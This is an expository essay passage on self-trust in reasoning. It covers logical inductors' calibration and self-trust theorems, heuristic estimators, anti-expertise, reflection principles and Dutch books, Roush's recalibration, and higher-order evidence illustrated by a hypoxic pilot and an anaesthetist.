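3. Set prices that leave the large trader almost nothing to gain. Imagine raising each price by the number of shares the large trader wants to buy and lowering it by the number it wants to sell, while staying between 0 and 1. Because orders vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices stays put under this adjustment. At those prices, the large trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't profit. The algorithm tries one set of fractions after another until it finds one close enough to limit the day's gain to 2⁻ⁿ dollars.

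Over all days, the large trader gains less than $1. If any single trader could gain without limit, so could its weighted copy, and the other copies could offset at most $2 of that gain. The large trader would then also gain without limit, which step 3 prevents. So no efficient trader exploits the market.

### What a logical inductor believes about itself

The results below concern lists of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that a program can write out quickly, even if the sentences are hard to prove. The results assume that the axioms are consistent and can describe computer programs. The sign ≈ means that the difference between the two sides approaches zero as n grows.

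Calibration is the easiest to check from outside. Suppose PA can prove or refute each sentence, and let wᵢ be 1 when the price Pᵢ(φᵢ) is between a and b, and 0 otherwise, with slightly blurred edges. Let tᵢ be 1 if φᵢ is a theorem and 0 if it isn't. If the inductor's prices fall in this range infinitely often, then

(w₁t₁ + … + wₙtₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

settles at a value between a and b, if it settles at all. For example, sentences priced at about 0.8 are true about 80% of the time. The exception matters when truths come in growing clusters. If one digit decides ten sentences, the next decides a hundred and so on, the success rate can swing forever, and the theorem promises only that it keeps returning to the right range.

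A forecaster can cheat at calibration, for instance by pricing some certainties at 0.8 to offset failures elsewhere. A stronger theorem rules this out. For any subset of the sentences that a fast program can identify, possibly using the prices, the average of Pᵢ(φᵢ) − tᵢ over that subset tends to 0, again if that average settles. A market that priced sums by the second bookkeeper's method might have a respectable overall record, but a trader who bet only on sums with a carry would exploit it.

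A logical inductor also comes to know its present credences. For any δₙ that shrinks to zero, there is an εₙ that also shrinks to zero, such that

if a + δₙ < Pₙ(φₙ) < b − δₙ, then Pₙ("a < Pₙ(φₙ) < b") > 1 − εₙ

If the price is outside the range by more than δₙ, the algorithm's credence in the statement is below εₙ. This is close to the 2013 principle, except that a computer can run the algorithm and the errors vanish only in the long run.

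Sentences about the inductor's own prices include liars. Let χₙ be equivalent to "Pₙ(χₙ) < 0.8". Then

Pₙ(χₙ) → 0.8

Traders would buy the sentence if its price were clearly below 0.8, because it would then be true, and sell it if the price were clearly above. The price therefore ends up so close to 0.8 that no fast program can tell which side it is on. MIRI's *New paper* (2016) describes the same behaviour for a threshold of 50%, with the price moving above and below it apparently at random. Without the rule that orders vary continuously, a trader could buy everything just below the threshold and sell everything at or above it, and no price would balance the market.

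On the consistency of its own axioms, an inductor over PA satisfies

Pₙ("PA has no proof of 0 = 1 with f(n) or fewer symbols") ≈ 1

for any computable f, however fast it grows. PA's own proofs of such statements get longer as f(n) grows, so if f grows fast enough, the inductor becomes confident long before the process can publish the proof.

A reasoner that assumes every system is consistent until it sees a contradiction would also satisfy this result, but the inductor can recognize inconsistent systems before it finds a contradiction. Given a list of inconsistent systems that a program can write out quickly, its credence on day n that the nth system is inconsistent tends to 1 as n grows, even if the shortest contradiction is far too long to find by day n. The inductor can also become confident in systems stronger than its own. For example, if ZFC is consistent, an inductor over PA comes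 to expect no contradiction in ZFC within f(n) symbols.

The algorithm's credence in Con(PA), which rules out contradictions with proofs of any length, never reaches 1. Suppose the price of a sentence that PA can't refute kept falling towards 0. A trader could spend 50 cents when the price fell below 1/2, 25 cents when it fell below 1/4, and so on, gaining at least one share each time. It would never spend more than $1, but in some plausible world its shares would grow in value without limit. The price must therefore stay above some positive number. By a similar argument, the price of a sentence that PA can't prove, such as Con(PA), must stay below some number less than 1 in the long run.

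The last two results concern later credences. Let m be a later day that is easy to calculate from n, such as 2n or 2ⁿ, and let Eₙ be the inductor's expected value on day n. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[Pₘ(φₙ)]

The inductor expects no net change in its credence. Suppose its credence in a conjecture will move to either 0.9 or 0.1, and it gives the first a probability of 1/4. Its credence today should be about 0.9 × 1/4 + 0.1 × 3/4 = 0.3. If it expected its credence to rise on average, a trader could profit by buying now and selling later.

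*Self-trust* goes further. Let I be 0 when Pₘ(φₙ) is at most p and 1 when it is clearly above p, with a gradual rise in between that gets steeper as n grows. Counting φₙ as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false,

Eₙ[φₙ × I] ≳ p × Eₙ[I]

where ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero". Roughly, if the inductor supposes that it will later have a credence above p in φₙ, then on that supposition its present credence is at least p. With a credence of 0.3 today, it would still consider the conjecture at least 95% likely on the supposition that its later credence will be above 0.95. Philosophers have debated a similar principle for human believers.

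The rise must be gradual because a sharp threshold would make the theorem false for some self-referential sentences. Let φₙ be the sentence "my credence in this sentence on day m will be below 0.5". If the inductor supposes that this credence will be 0.5 or more, it should conclude that φₙ is false and not defer to its later self. With a gradual threshold, the inductor can trust its later credences in general while still recognising that they will be unreliable for sentences like φₙ.

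### Why this doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem

In the limit, a logical inductor over PA has credence 1 in exactly the sentences PA proves. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ ("if PA proves φ, then φ") only if it proves φ. So the inductor's credence in □φ → φ converges to 1 exactly when PA proves φ.

For the wrong sum used earlier, the statement "if PA proves that 58 + 67 = 115, then 58 + 67 = 115" is equivalent to Con(PA), so the inductor's credence in it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. But its credence on day n that PA has no proof of the wrong sum within f(n) symbols tends to 1 as n grows. The inductor can be this confident without a proof, whereas a theorem prover would need to find one first.

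The self-trust theorem is also about the inductor's later prices. It says that, on the supposition that the inductor's later credence in φ will be above p, its current credence in φ is approximately p or higher. The theorem does not justify inferring φ outright from the fact that the inductor will believe φ.

Smullyan's reasoner ran into trouble because she could always tell for certain whether she believed the note "You will never believe this sentence". For a reasoner with credences, the note would read "Your credence in this sentence is below 0.5". A logical inductor's credence in this note converges to 0.5, where it doesn't know its own credence precisely enough to decide whether the note is true, so Smullyan's argument doesn't apply to it.

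### Slow convergence and unquestioned axioms

All these guarantees hold in the long run, and nobody can calculate how long that is. Suppose a program could give, for every theorem φ and every ε, a day after which φ's price would always be above 1 − ε. We could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking, for smaller and smaller ε, whether the sentence's price is above 1 − ε after the day the program gives. If the sentence is a theorem, the search finds a proof. If not, its price stays below some number less than 1, so it eventually fails a check. But no program can decide provability in PA, so no program can give these days.

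A logical inductor still meets the criterion if someone sets all its prices to 0 for the first billion days. An engineer who inspects one on a given day therefore can't conclude from the theorems that its credences are any good yet. The algorithm is also far too slow to use, and there is no way to tell it which questions to think about.

Even with unlimited time, the algorithm would not be right about all of arithmetic. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses Tarski's theorem to show that no probability assignment definable in arithmetic can match arithmetical truth. The credences that a computable inductor approaches are definable in arithmetic, so they cannot match the truth for every statement. Con(PA) is one exception, because the inductor's credence in it never reaches 1.

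The inductor becomes certain of its axioms even if they are false, which is a more serious problem for a reasoner that may be unsound. The deductive process outputs the axioms as proved sentences, so their probabilities go to 1. For example, an inductor over Solovay's E, which is PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, becomes certain that PA has a proof of 0 = 1. Because E is consistent, the inductor's probability that no such proof exists within f(n) symbols also goes to 1 as n grows, for any computable f.

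The inductor would pass all the tests above. Its calibration would look perfect, because tᵢ records whether a sentence is a theorem of E, not whether it is true. It would know its own credences, expect no net change in them and trust its later credences, even though they share its mistake. The self-trust theorem is therefore no evidence that a reasoner's axioms are sound.

An inconsistent stream is even worse. If the process had published everything Lean's kernel accepted in July 2026, including Gopinathan's proof of False, no plausible world would have remained from that day on. No later trade could then count as exploitation, so any prices would satisfy the criterion.

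The designers can reduce the risk by leaving out doubtful axioms. If an inductor starts from a weak arithmetic, it treats the remaining axioms of PA as conjectures. In the limit it gives them positive credence, without becoming certain of those that the weak arithmetic can't prove. The designers can later add an axiom by conditioning on it, which gives a logical inductor for the enlarged system. But the inductor still has to accept whatever the deductive process publishes.

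### Arguments that later arguments can overturn

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, study conclusions that stay open to revision. Their main example is twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by 2, like 11 and 13. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would hold with probability about 1/(ln N)², so there should be about N/(ln N)² pairs up to N. This number grows without limit, and treating the pairs as independent of one another gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many.

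The same reasoning gives a probability of 1 that infinitely many pairs x and x + 1 are both prime. But one of any two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Once someone notices this, the estimate drops from 1 to 0, a change that conditionalization could never make. It can happen here because a probability of 1 in a heuristic argument means only that no known reason counts against the conclusion. It accounts for chance but not for the possibility that someone will find an unnoticed connection.

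Christiano and colleagues call the rule behind these estimates the *presumption of independence*, which means treating two things as unrelated until an argument shows otherwise. They estimated from a random sample that they could find a convincing argument of this kind for over 75% of the unsolved problems in number theory listed on Wikipedia. They cautioned that without a formal rule, they couldn't measure how often such arguments mislead.

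To make this precise, they define a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a quantity X and a set of arguments π₁, …, πₙ and returns a best guess Ẽ(X, π₁, …, πₙ). They list six properties it should have:

- Its estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Its estimate of aX + bY is a times its estimate of X plus b times its estimate of Y.
- If there is a proof that X is at least 0, some argument makes its estimate at least 0, whatever other arguments it receives.
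- Irrelevant arguments make no difference.
- Repeating or reordering arguments makes no difference.
- If no argument connects X and Y, its estimate of XY is the product of its estimates of X and Y.

They knew of no estimator with all six properties. One simple candidate takes the midpoint between the best proved bounds. Suppose A and B are each either 0 or 1 and nobody can prove anything more about them. The candidate then estimates each of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) at 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, but they should add up to 1, because exactly one of the products is 1 and the rest are 0.

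Christiano and colleagues don't require every valid argument to improve the estimate, because a reasoner that accepts valid corrections one at a time may get less accurate before it gets more accurate. Twin primes are an example. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is odd too, which makes it twice as likely to be prime and doubles the estimate. Corrections for divisibility by 3, 5 and so on bring it back down to about 1.32 times the original. If 1.32 is right, a reasoner that has corrected only for oddness is further from the truth than one that has made no corrections.

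*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) proposes a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its best guess for a quantity is 10, it should have no reason to expect the true value to be higher rather than lower. This closely resembles the logical inductor's expectation of no net change. Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), studies the problem for circuits built from simple logical operations and presents it as a search for general rules that could cover a very large class of arguments.

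A heuristic estimator would handle some errors better than a logical inductor, because it could revise even a conclusion it had given probability 1. But the third property prevents it from revising a conclusion that has been proved. If its proof system were Solovay's E and someone supplied the proof that PA is inconsistent, it would have to give that statement probability 1 no matter what arguments came later.

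## A believer who thinks its own confidence is misplaced

In the long run, a logical inductor expects its later credences to be right on average. People often have reason to expect less of themselves. Anyone who watches the second bookkeeper for a week can say that her totals are wrong whenever a sum needs a carry, and she can say the same about last week's totals. She would find it much harder to say about a total she believes now, because the rules of probability largely prevent her from being confident in a total while expecting it to be wrong.

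### The anti-expert

The philosopher Roy Sorensen studied the extreme case. A person is an *anti-expert* about a claim p if she believes p and p is false, or doesn't believe p and p is true. Suppose she is consistent, knows what she believes and draws the obvious conclusions. She then can't think that she is an anti-expert about p:

- If she believes p, she knows that she does. As an anti-expert, she must then be wrong, so she has to conclude that p is false, which contradicts her belief.
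- If she doesn't believe p, she knows that too. She has to conclude that p is true, and then she does believe it.

In *A New Anti-Expertise Dilemma*, Raleigh discusses an example from Earl Conee. A neurologist has watched many trials of a device that makes people believe their brains are in state S exactly when they aren't. Then someone puts the device on her own head. Conee thinks she should suspend judgement about S. But she knows that she doesn't believe her brain is in S, and that if she doesn't believe it, her brain is in S. Conee has to let her accept both premises without concluding that her brain is in S.

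Sorensen thought this set too low a standard for rationality. He recommended that she refuse to believe that the device works on her, however good the evidence from the trials. That is a lot to ask, and such a refusal isn't always possible. A note like the one Smullyan's reasoner found, "You do not believe this sentence", makes its reader an anti-expert by its meaning alone, so she has no evidence to reject. Raleigh's own example is the thought "I am not in this total mental state", where the state includes the thought itself. He argues that a person can work out by reflection alone that she has no stable position on whether to believe it.

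### A five per cent doubt

Most self-doubt is milder. Suppose a woman's credence in q is above 0.99, but she also thinks there is more than a 5% chance that she is badly wrong about q. She is badly wrong if her credence is above 0.99 and q is false, or if it is below 0.01 and q is true.

If she knows her own credence, she can rule out the second possibility, leaving only the first, which amounts to "q is false". Her credence in "q is false" is therefore above 0.05, so her credence in q is below 0.95, which contradicts the assumption that it was above 0.99.

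Slightly imperfect self-knowledge doesn't help. Suppose she gives a 2% chance to her credence being below 0.01. The first way of being badly wrong still can't be more likely than q being false, which she gives less than a 1% chance. The second has at most a 2% chance. Together they come to less than 3%, short of the 5% she wanted.

A coherent believer can still admit to making mistakes, but only at the rate her credences imply. If she holds a thousand claims at 0.99 each, she should expect ten of them to be false, and she can't coherently expect fifty.

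Egan and Elga (2005), in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid*, prove limits on how far a person can reasonably consider herself mistaken about a subject. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, retells their story of Professor X, who looks up a geologist's record, finds it terrible, and then learns that she is the geologist. Egan and Elga say her bad record is evidence that her present views are mistaken, so she should change her opinions about geology until she is no longer an anti-expert. Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, replies that it can sometimes be more rational for real people to think of themselves as anti-experts.

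Egan and Elga also give a milder example, about a teacher whose memory is getting worse. He lowers his credence that a student is called Sarah from 0.99 to 0.90. Then he overhears someone call her Kate. Suppose he is 20 times as likely to hear this if her name isn't Sarah. His credence falls from 0.90 to about 0.31. If he had kept it at 0.99, it would have fallen only to about 0.83.

Sherrilyn Roush, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on self-doubt, objects that the calculation doesn't show why news about the teacher's memory should have lowered his credence from 0.99 to 0.90. It shows only what he should do with new evidence after that. To have a reason to lower his credence, he would need to think that he is unreliable now, which coherence forbids while his credence is still 0.99. If he thinks only that he used to be unreliable, Roush argues, he has no reason to change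 his present view. He must therefore be incoherent, revise without a reason, or ignore the news.

A defender of Egan and Elga could answer that the teacher formed his belief in the past, using the memory he now distrusts, so a past fault does bear on it. He may also have had a credence of 0.90 all along in "she is Sarah, given that I do badly on a memory test". He then conditionalizes to 0.90 as soon as he sees his result, and never has to doubt a credence he still holds. This seems right, but Roush can then ask why 0.90 was the right conditional credence to have.

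### Respecting one's own credences

The conflict can be put as a single principle. Let P(q) be a person's present credence in q. The *synchronic reflection* principle, which Christensen also calls *self-respect*, is

P(q | P(q) = x) = x

According to one principle, an agent's credence in q, on the supposition that her credence in q is x, should be x. This isn't trivial, because the supposition might count as evidence that x is too high. A doctor who hasn't slept for 36 hours seems to violate the principle if, on the supposition that her credence in an embolism is 0.9, she thinks an embolism is less than 90% likely.

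A coherent person who is certain of her own credences, and right about them, must obey the principle. Supposing something she is already certain of doesn't change her credences, so P(q | P(q) = x) equals P(q), which is x.

Christensen denies that rationality requires such certainty. Even someone who always read her own mind correctly would need evidence that she did, and no evidence could justify complete certainty. Without that certainty, the principle has counterexamples. Suppose psychologists tell Christensen that many people have a hidden credence of about 0.0001 that they are the Messiah. He doubts that he is one of these people, but he can't rule it out. Even supposing that he is, he should put the chance that he is the Messiah far below 0.0001, because so many other people have the same credence, and this violates the principle.

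He can do so coherently because he thinks he probably doesn't have the credence he distrusts. Christensen's other example removes that excuse. A man planning a walk suspects that he is too optimistic about the weather:

- On the supposition that his credence in sun is 0.8, he thinks sun 60% likely.
- He is 90% sure that his credence in sun is 0.8.
- His credence in sun is in fact 0.8.

The first two lines contribute 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 to his credence in sun. The remaining 10% can add at most 0.1. Coherence therefore requires a credence between 0.54 and 0.64, but his is 0.8.

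Christensen doesn't think this gives a person's own beliefs any special authority. Suppose the man's wife also has a credence of 0.8 in sun, and he distrusts her credence in the same way as his own. If he is 90% sure what her credence is, the same calculation requires him to lower his own credence below 0.8. In both cases, he has failed to use evidence that he himself thinks bears on the weather.

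### What a losing bet reveals

Philosophers often defend rules for credences with a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that a person considers fair but that together guarantee her a loss. Someone with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails will pay 75 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the coin lands heads, and 75 cents for another worth $1 if it lands tails. The two tickets cost her $1.50 and will return $1.

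Violations of self-respect lead to sure losses too. Suppose a woman thinks A only 10% likely on the supposition that her credence in A is 0.5, and she is 20% sure that it is 0.5. In a version of Christensen's example, a bookmaker who knows her actual credences offers her these bets:

1. She wins £0.80 if her credence in A is 0.5, and otherwise loses £0.20.
2. If her credence in A is 0.5, she loses £9 if A is true and wins £1 if it is false. Otherwise the bet is off.
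3. The bookmaker offers this bet only if her credence in A is 0.5. She wins £5 if A is true and loses £5 if it is false.

She considers each bet fair when she gets it. If her credence isn't 0.5, she loses 20 pence on the first bet and the others don't apply. If it is 0.5, she loses £3.20 whether or not A is true.

Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, argues that a sure loss can reveal either *incoherence* or *self-doubt*. To tell which, one holds the bets fixed and asks how they would pay in every possible world, including worlds where the person's credences are different. The two coin tickets lose 50 cents in every world, which reveals incoherence. If the woman's credence in A isn't 0.5, she holds only the first two bets, which would win £1.80 in a world where her credence was 0.5 and A was false. She is sure to lose only because of a fact about her own mind that the bookmaker knows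 and she doesn't, so her loss reveals self-doubt. Incoherence is like believing both A and not-A, which can't both be true, while self-doubt is like suspecting that one believes both, a suspicion that may well be true.

Briggs mainly discusses the version of the principle for later credences, which requires your credence in a claim today, given that your credence in it tomorrow will be x, to be x. Someone who expects to take a drug that makes people 99% confident that they can fly should not follow it. Briggs shows that, under some idealizing assumptions, the principle holds for someone who is certain that she will conditionalize on true evidence. Anyone else should subtract from x the error she expects in her later credence. Suppose you are 90% sure that a magician knows how a fair coin landed, and you know that he will convince you completely whatever he says. If he says heads, there is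 a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed right, and a 5% chance that he guessed wrong. Your credence in heads today, given that you will become certain of heads, should therefore be 0.95.

Zollman and Dorst (2024) point out in *Reflection, Introspection, and Book* that such betting arguments assume the person is known to act reliably on her credences. They describe an agent whose credence that a fair coin will land heads is 0.5 today. Tomorrow it will be 1 if the coin lands heads and still 0.5 if it lands tails, so her expected credence tomorrow is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. If she knew tomorrow's credence, she could work out how the coin landed, but if it lands tails, she won't be sure what her credence is.

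If she has to post her credences as prices, a bookmaker can exploit her. Today he buys a $1 ticket on heads from her for 50 cents. If her price tomorrow is still 50 cents, the coin must have landed tails, so he sells her two worthless tickets on heads for $1 in all. He makes 50 cents whether the coin lands heads or tails. But she can draw the same conclusion from the price she is about to post. If she does, she becomes certain of tails and the bookmaker's plan fails, but she also no longer violates the principle.

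If the bookmaker must fix all his offers before seeing any of her behaviour, he can't guarantee a profit from her. Zollman and Dorst conclude that such violations can last only if something makes the connection between credence and action unclear. For example, a person who takes an even bet may still wonder whether she is 50% confident, or is 40% confident and acted on impulse. The betting arguments therefore don't settle whether lasting self-doubt is irrational, because they count against it only for people who can infer their credences from their own behaviour.

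### Comparing confidence with success

Roush, in *Second Guessing*, starts from a different comparison. Instead of asking what a person's credence should be given that it is x, Roush asks how often the world agrees with her when it is x. Let PR stand for objective probability, which she can estimate from her track record. Her *calibration curve* gives, for each level of confidence x, a success rate y:

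PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

Roush's rule is that someone who knows both her credence and her success rate should adopt the success rate:

P(q | P(q) = x and PR(q | P(q) = x) = y) = y

Suppose a woman is 90% sure that a contract expires in June, but believes that claims she is 90% sure of come true only 70% of the time. She should lower her credence to 70%. The argument rests on David Lewis's *Principal Principle*, which says that a person's credence in a claim should match what she takes to be its objective chance. She believes that claims she is 90% sure of have a 70% objective chance of being true, and this is one of those claims, so she should take its objective chance to be 70%.

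This gives her the reason that was missing from Egan and Elga's advice, and lets her work out how much to change her confidence. It can raise her confidence if her record shows that she is too cautious. Her original judgement still matters because it determines which point on the curve applies, and someone can be badly overconfident at 90% but accurate at 60%.

Roush points out that the probability rules alone allow this kind of doubt. The woman can have a credence of 0.9 in q, be 99% sure that she has it, and give a 50% chance to her success rate at that level being only 70%, because nothing in those rules ties credences to objective rates. But she can't hold all three if she also accepts Roush's rule. She gives at least 49% to the combination of having a credence of 0.9 and a success rate of 70%, and in that case the probability of q under the rule is only 0.7. Even if q were certain in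 every other case, her credence couldn't exceed 0.49 × 0.7 + 0.51 = 0.853, so she has to lower it from 0.9. If she thinks her success rate at this level is equally likely to be 70% or 90%, her credence should be about 80%.

A forecaster who updates only by conditionalizing can't simply add such corrections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* cites the statistician A. P. Dawid's result that a forecaster becomes incoherent if she revises her predictions because a finite record of them suggests, however strongly, that she is miscalibrated. Roush's approach is meant to avoid this by giving the forecaster credences about her own success rate, so that the record becomes ordinary evidence.

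How well the rule works in practice depends on the record. Suppose half of the second bookkeeper's sums need a carry, so half her totals are right. Recalibration would make her 50% confident in every total. That is better than certainty, but too low for 52 + 31 and too high for 58 + 67. If she kept separate records for sums with and without a carry, she would learn to reject her answer of 115 for 58 + 67. She still wouldn't know that the answer is 125, because recalibration changes only how much she trusts her method.

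### Does the correction have to be repeated?

The woman with the contract is now 70% confident. Suppose her record shows that claims she holds with 70% confidence turn out to be true only 60% of the time, and those she holds with 60% confidence only 55% of the time. It may seem that she should lower her confidence to 60%, then to 55%, and so on.

She should stop at 70%. The record for the 70% level covers claims to which she gave 70% before any correction, and she gave this one 90%. Similarly, someone whose bathroom scale reads two kilos too high subtracts two kilos only once. To correct again, she would need a different record, showing how often claims come true when her *corrected* credence is 70%. If 65% of them did, she should move to 65%. Roush also holds that recalibration gives a principled way of knowing when to stop second-guessing oneself.

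David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) that reason by itself never allows us to stop. He observed that merchants don't rely on an accountant's skill alone for long accounts. But a long account is only a series of simple additions, so even a simple addition must be less than certain. The argument then goes roughly as follows:

1. Whenever we reach a conclusion, we should allow for the chance that our faculties have misled us, which lowers our confidence.
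2. Our estimate of that chance is also a product of our faculties, so we should allow for an error in it too.
3. Even if this second check is favourable, it is itself only probable, so it weakens the original conclusion further.
4. The same goes for every later check, and no finite amount of confidence can survive being reduced without end.

Hume didn't expect anyone to give up their beliefs because of this. He thought that after the first few steps the reflections become too strained to affect us, and we go on judging as naturally as we breathe. He took this to show that belief is more a matter of feeling than of reasoning. This is plausible as psychology, but it doesn't establish whether we are entitled to stop reflecting at that point.

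The last step of the argument is mathematically mistaken. If every check removes a tenth of the remaining confidence, fifty checks leave about 0.5% of the original. But if the first check removes a tenth, the second a hundredth, the third a thousandth, and so on, about 89% remains however many checks follow. Hume could reply that nothing guarantees that later doubts will shrink this fast.

A better objection is that step 3 confuses uncertainty about an estimate with a reason to lower it. Suppose the woman worries that her success rate of 70% may be wrong. If it is equally likely to be 60% or 80%, the average is still 70%, and her credence shouldn't change. Cutting it anyway would also break the rules of probability. If every doubt takes a tenth off her credence in "the contract expires in June", it should do the same to her credence in "the contract doesn't expire in June". The two would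 go from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.63 and 0.27, and with further doubts both would approach zero, although one of the claims must be true.

A later doubt can raise her credence. If she discovers that whoever kept her record marked some of her correct predictions as failures, she has a reason to doubt her earlier doubt, and her credence should go back up towards 90%.

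## A pilot who may be short of oxygen

The woman with the contract could correct her confidence because she had a long record of past predictions. A pilot may have only a warning that something could be wrong with her now. She works out from her instruments that she has enough fuel to fly fifty miles past the airport where she had planned to land. Then she sees that she is at 10,500 feet. Above about 10,000 feet, pilots risk *hypoxia*, a lack of oxygen that impairs their thinking. They rarely notice it at first and often feel particularly good.

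In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence*, the pilot knows that people doing this kind of calculation at this altitude get it right only 50% of the time. Her own calculation happens to be correct, but she can't tell.

An altimeter reading is *higher-order evidence*, meaning evidence about how well the pilot has reasoned rather than about the fuel itself. Philosophers disagree about whether and how it should change what she thinks about the fuel.

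### A leak, a bad gauge and a bad pilot

If the pilot sees fuel leaking from the tank, she has evidence that her conclusion is false. The philosopher John Pollock called this a *rebutting defeater*. If she learns instead that her fuel gauge sticks at high readings, she has no evidence that the tank is low, but the reading no longer supports her conclusion. Pollock called this an *undercutting defeater*.

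Hypoxia is more like the bad gauge than the leak, because both threaten the connection between her evidence and her conclusion. But after learning about the gauge, she can still say that she reasoned well from what she knew at the time, which she can't say after seeing the altimeter. Hypoxia would also give her the same reason to doubt whichever answer she had reached, while if the gauge sticks at high readings, she has to distrust "I have enough fuel" but not "I have too little".

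The most important difference between a stuck gauge and hypoxia is that hypoxia gives only the pilot a reason to doubt her conclusion, just as the sleepless doctor's tiredness gave only the doctor a reason to doubt the embolism. A colleague on the ground who does the same calculation from the same readings has to give up the conclusion if the gauge sticks, but not if the pilot is short of oxygen.

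Christensen discusses a similar oddity, noticed by Thomas Kelly, in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). Alice draws a conclusion from some evidence and tells Ben, who has the same evidence but hasn't made up his mind. Ben can reasonably take her opinion as some support for the conclusion, but Alice can't do the same, because she would be counting her own belief as a further reason for itself. According to Christensen, this is because Alice's thinking can check Ben's but not her own.

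Christensen argues that such evidence matters even to someone who reasons perfectly. A perfect reasoner could get strong evidence that someone had slipped her a drug that makes false claims seem obviously true. The evidence would be misleading, but being perfect would not entitle her to ignore it. She would have to give up a conclusion even though she had correctly seen that it followed.

### Holding firm, giving way, or weighing both

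One answer is that the pilot should keep her conclusion. She calculated correctly, so her instruments support it as well as ever. Michael Titelbaum argues that mistakes about what rationality requires are themselves failures of rationality, and Declan Smithies argues that an ideally rational person always knows what her evidence supports. On these views, an ideal pilot would dismiss the warning. But she would then be entitled to fly out over the ocean with a plane full of passengers, which looks reckless.

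Another answer is that she should become only about 50% confident that she has enough fuel. This is cautious, but she would give up a well-founded belief even if she has plenty of oxygen.

Kelly later proposed weighing both levels of evidence, so that the outcome depends on how strong each is. This fits many ordinary cases. You can carry on as before if a known practical joker tells you with a smirk that you have taken a hallucinogen, but you probably can't if a trusted friend tells you.

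But it is hard to see how the weighing would work in the cockpit. Given the formula for fuel use, it follows by simple mathematics that the readings indicate enough fuel. No evidence could support a claim more strongly than that, so a straightforward weighing would always favor the mathematics over the altimeter reading.

### Setting the calculation aside

Christensen, in *Rationality for the Self-Aware*, spells out how the pilot could use the mathematics to dismiss the warning:

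1. The formula shows that my readings indicate enough fuel.
2. That is the answer I got.
3. So whatever the altitude has done to me, it hasn't spoiled this calculation.

If she is thinking clearly, both premises are true and the conclusion follows. But she can establish line 1 only by relying on the calculation that is in doubt. Christensen therefore holds that she must *bracket* that calculation. When she judges how reliable she is, she may use her altitude and pilots' usual record at that altitude, but not the reasoning that the warning gives her reason to doubt. This requirement is known as *Independence*.

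Kelly objects that bracketing makes rationality too easy. Someone who got the calculation wrong could set it aside, lower her confidence, and end up as rational as someone who got it right. Christensen replies that she has responded well to one piece of evidence, but that this doesn't make up for her earlier mistake.

It is also unclear how much of her reasoning a person has to bracket. If she had to distrust all of it, she would also have to distrust the reasoning that led her to distrust it. Christensen and Katia Vavova distinguish two versions of the rule. Under the first, you must revise a belief unless you have independent reason to trust yourself. This leads to widespread scepticism, because once you have bracketed enough, you have nothing left to support that trust. Under the second, you must revise only if you have independent reason to think you are mistaken. The pilot has such a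 reason, since she can read an altimeter. The second bookkeeper has none until a customer complains, so this version is no help before then.

Bracketing can even require a person to break the rules of probability. In another of Christensen's examples, a reliable friend gives the pilot a note with two facts:

- Karla was born in May if and only if Kayla wasn't.
- Either Kayla was born in May, or Layla and Lola both were.

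The pilot works out that if Karla was born in May, so was Layla. Then she sees the altimeter. She has no reason to doubt the note, so she might keep a credence of 0.95 that both facts are true while lowering her credence in the conclusion to 0.6. But the conclusion follows from the two facts, so coherence requires her credence in it to be at least 0.95.

Christensen accepts this result and calls it an *epistemic dilemma*. Rationality requires the pilot to respect both logic and the evidence about her own thinking, and here she can't do both. Lowering her confidence is the better choice, though it leaves her beliefs imperfect.

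Maria Lasonen-Aarnio takes such conflicts as a reason to deny that higher-order evidence should change the pilot's view of the fuel. If evidence that you have misapplied a rule can override the rule, then evidence that you have misapplied the overriding rule can override that one too. The series of rules either never ends or stops at a rule that no evidence can override. If we accept one such rule, she asks, why not say that the rules for calculating fuel can't be overridden either? This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a complete set of rules. It is less of a problem for the pilot, because she has evidence against her arithmetic but none against her policy of taking altimeters seriously.

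### Anton and Ana

Sliwa and Horowitz's *Respecting All The Evidence* uses a numerical example to work out how far confidence should fall. Anton, an anaesthetist, has to choose between dose A and dose B. He studies the patient's medical evidence, which settles the matter if read correctly, and rightly concludes that the dose is B. The hospital's chef then confesses to having put reason-distorting mushrooms in Anton's frittata. Doctors under their influence choose the right dose only 60% of the time. The chef had picked up ordinary porcini by mistake, but neither the chef nor Anton knows this.

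In the next room, Anton's colleague Ana has studied the same evidence, reasoned badly and concluded that the dose is A. She hears the same confession.

*Guess calibration*, a rule that the philosopher Roger White discussed without fully endorsing it, says:

If you conclude that p, your credence in p should equal your prior expected reliability about p.

"Prior" means you estimate your reliability without using the reasoning in question. "Expected" means you average over the success rates you think possible, as in Roush's recalibration.

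Under guess calibration, Anton should have a credence of 0.6 in dose B and Ana a credence of 0.6 in dose A. Both then count as fully rational, although only one of them read the evidence correctly. The rule has the same defect when there are no mushrooms. Suppose some evidence supports p to degree 0.8, and a woman with no reason to doubt herself makes a mistake for the first time in her life and concludes not-p. She expects to be right 80% of the time with evidence like this, so her credence of 0.8 in not-p counts as rational under guess calibration.

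Sliwa and Horowitz therefore propose *evidential calibration*:

If your evidence favours p over not-p, your credence in p should equal the expected reliability of your educated guess that p.

The medical evidence favours B, so both doctors should have a credence of 0.6 in B. Anton does, but Ana's credence is 0.4. The medical evidence determines which dose they should favour, and the chef's news determines how confident they should be in it.

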